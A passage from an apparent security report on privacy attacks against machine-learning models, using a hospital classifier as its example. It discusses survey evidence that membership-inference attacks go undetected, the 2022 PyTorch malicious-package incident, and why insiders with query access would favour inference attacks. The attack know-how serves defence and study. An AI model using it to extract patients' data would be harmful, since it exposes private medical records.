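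No one knows which of these detection rates is closest to the truth. Grosse and colleagues tried to find out in their 2023 survey by asking respondents to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested people were guessing, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Kumar and colleagues had found earlier that security engineers mostly couldn't detect or respond to attacks on machine learning. In their interviews, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure machine learning systems.

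Kumar and colleagues recommend that organisations attack their own models and check whether they can trace the attacks in their logs. The hospital could have a colleague run 50 membership tests through a clinic's account, then ask its security team to find them. If the team found none, the hospital would know that having no recorded attacks was very weak evidence that none had occurred. The exercise would also cost much less than another survey.

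### Cheaper ways to get the same data

The lack of recorded cases may also mean that attackers rarely bother with inference attacks. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories argue that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than the mathematical attacks researchers study. They warn that many academic attacks could fail in real conditions.

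In one of their examples, from late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. The installation software installed the malicious package by default, and the package collected usernames, system settings and files from the developers' home directories. An attacker who could read the files of the hospital's developers in this way might find the training data or a password for it.

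A stolen training file contains all 5,000 patients' records, with no false alarms, while a membership test gives only a probable answer about one patient, and only if the attacker already has most of that patient's record. A thief who wants to sell medical data or hold it to ransom therefore has almost no reason to choose the membership test. Similarly, one practitioner who responded to the 2022 survey thought that traditional attacks "still seem to be most prevalent" against AI.

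This is a good explanation for why organised criminals don't use inference attacks, and it would hold even if every attack were detected. But Smith and Ingram's explanation applies only if the attacker already has access to the organisation's computers. Getting that access can be difficult and is usually a crime. Inference may be easier for someone who can already query the model.

Sometimes an inference attack is the only way to get the data. A hospital may have deleted its patients' records after training a classifier on them, or stored them on a machine with no internet connection, while leaving the classifier open to its partners. The distillation campaigns show that attackers will send huge numbers of queries when the files they would prefer to steal are well guarded.

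The people most likely to prefer inference are therefore those, such as employers, insurers or relatives, who already have an account and want to know something about a particular person. They would have no use for the other 4,999 records and might never consider breaking into a hospital's network. Their queries would be the hardest to distinguish from legitimate ones, so any membership tests they run are unlikely to appear in the incident records described here.
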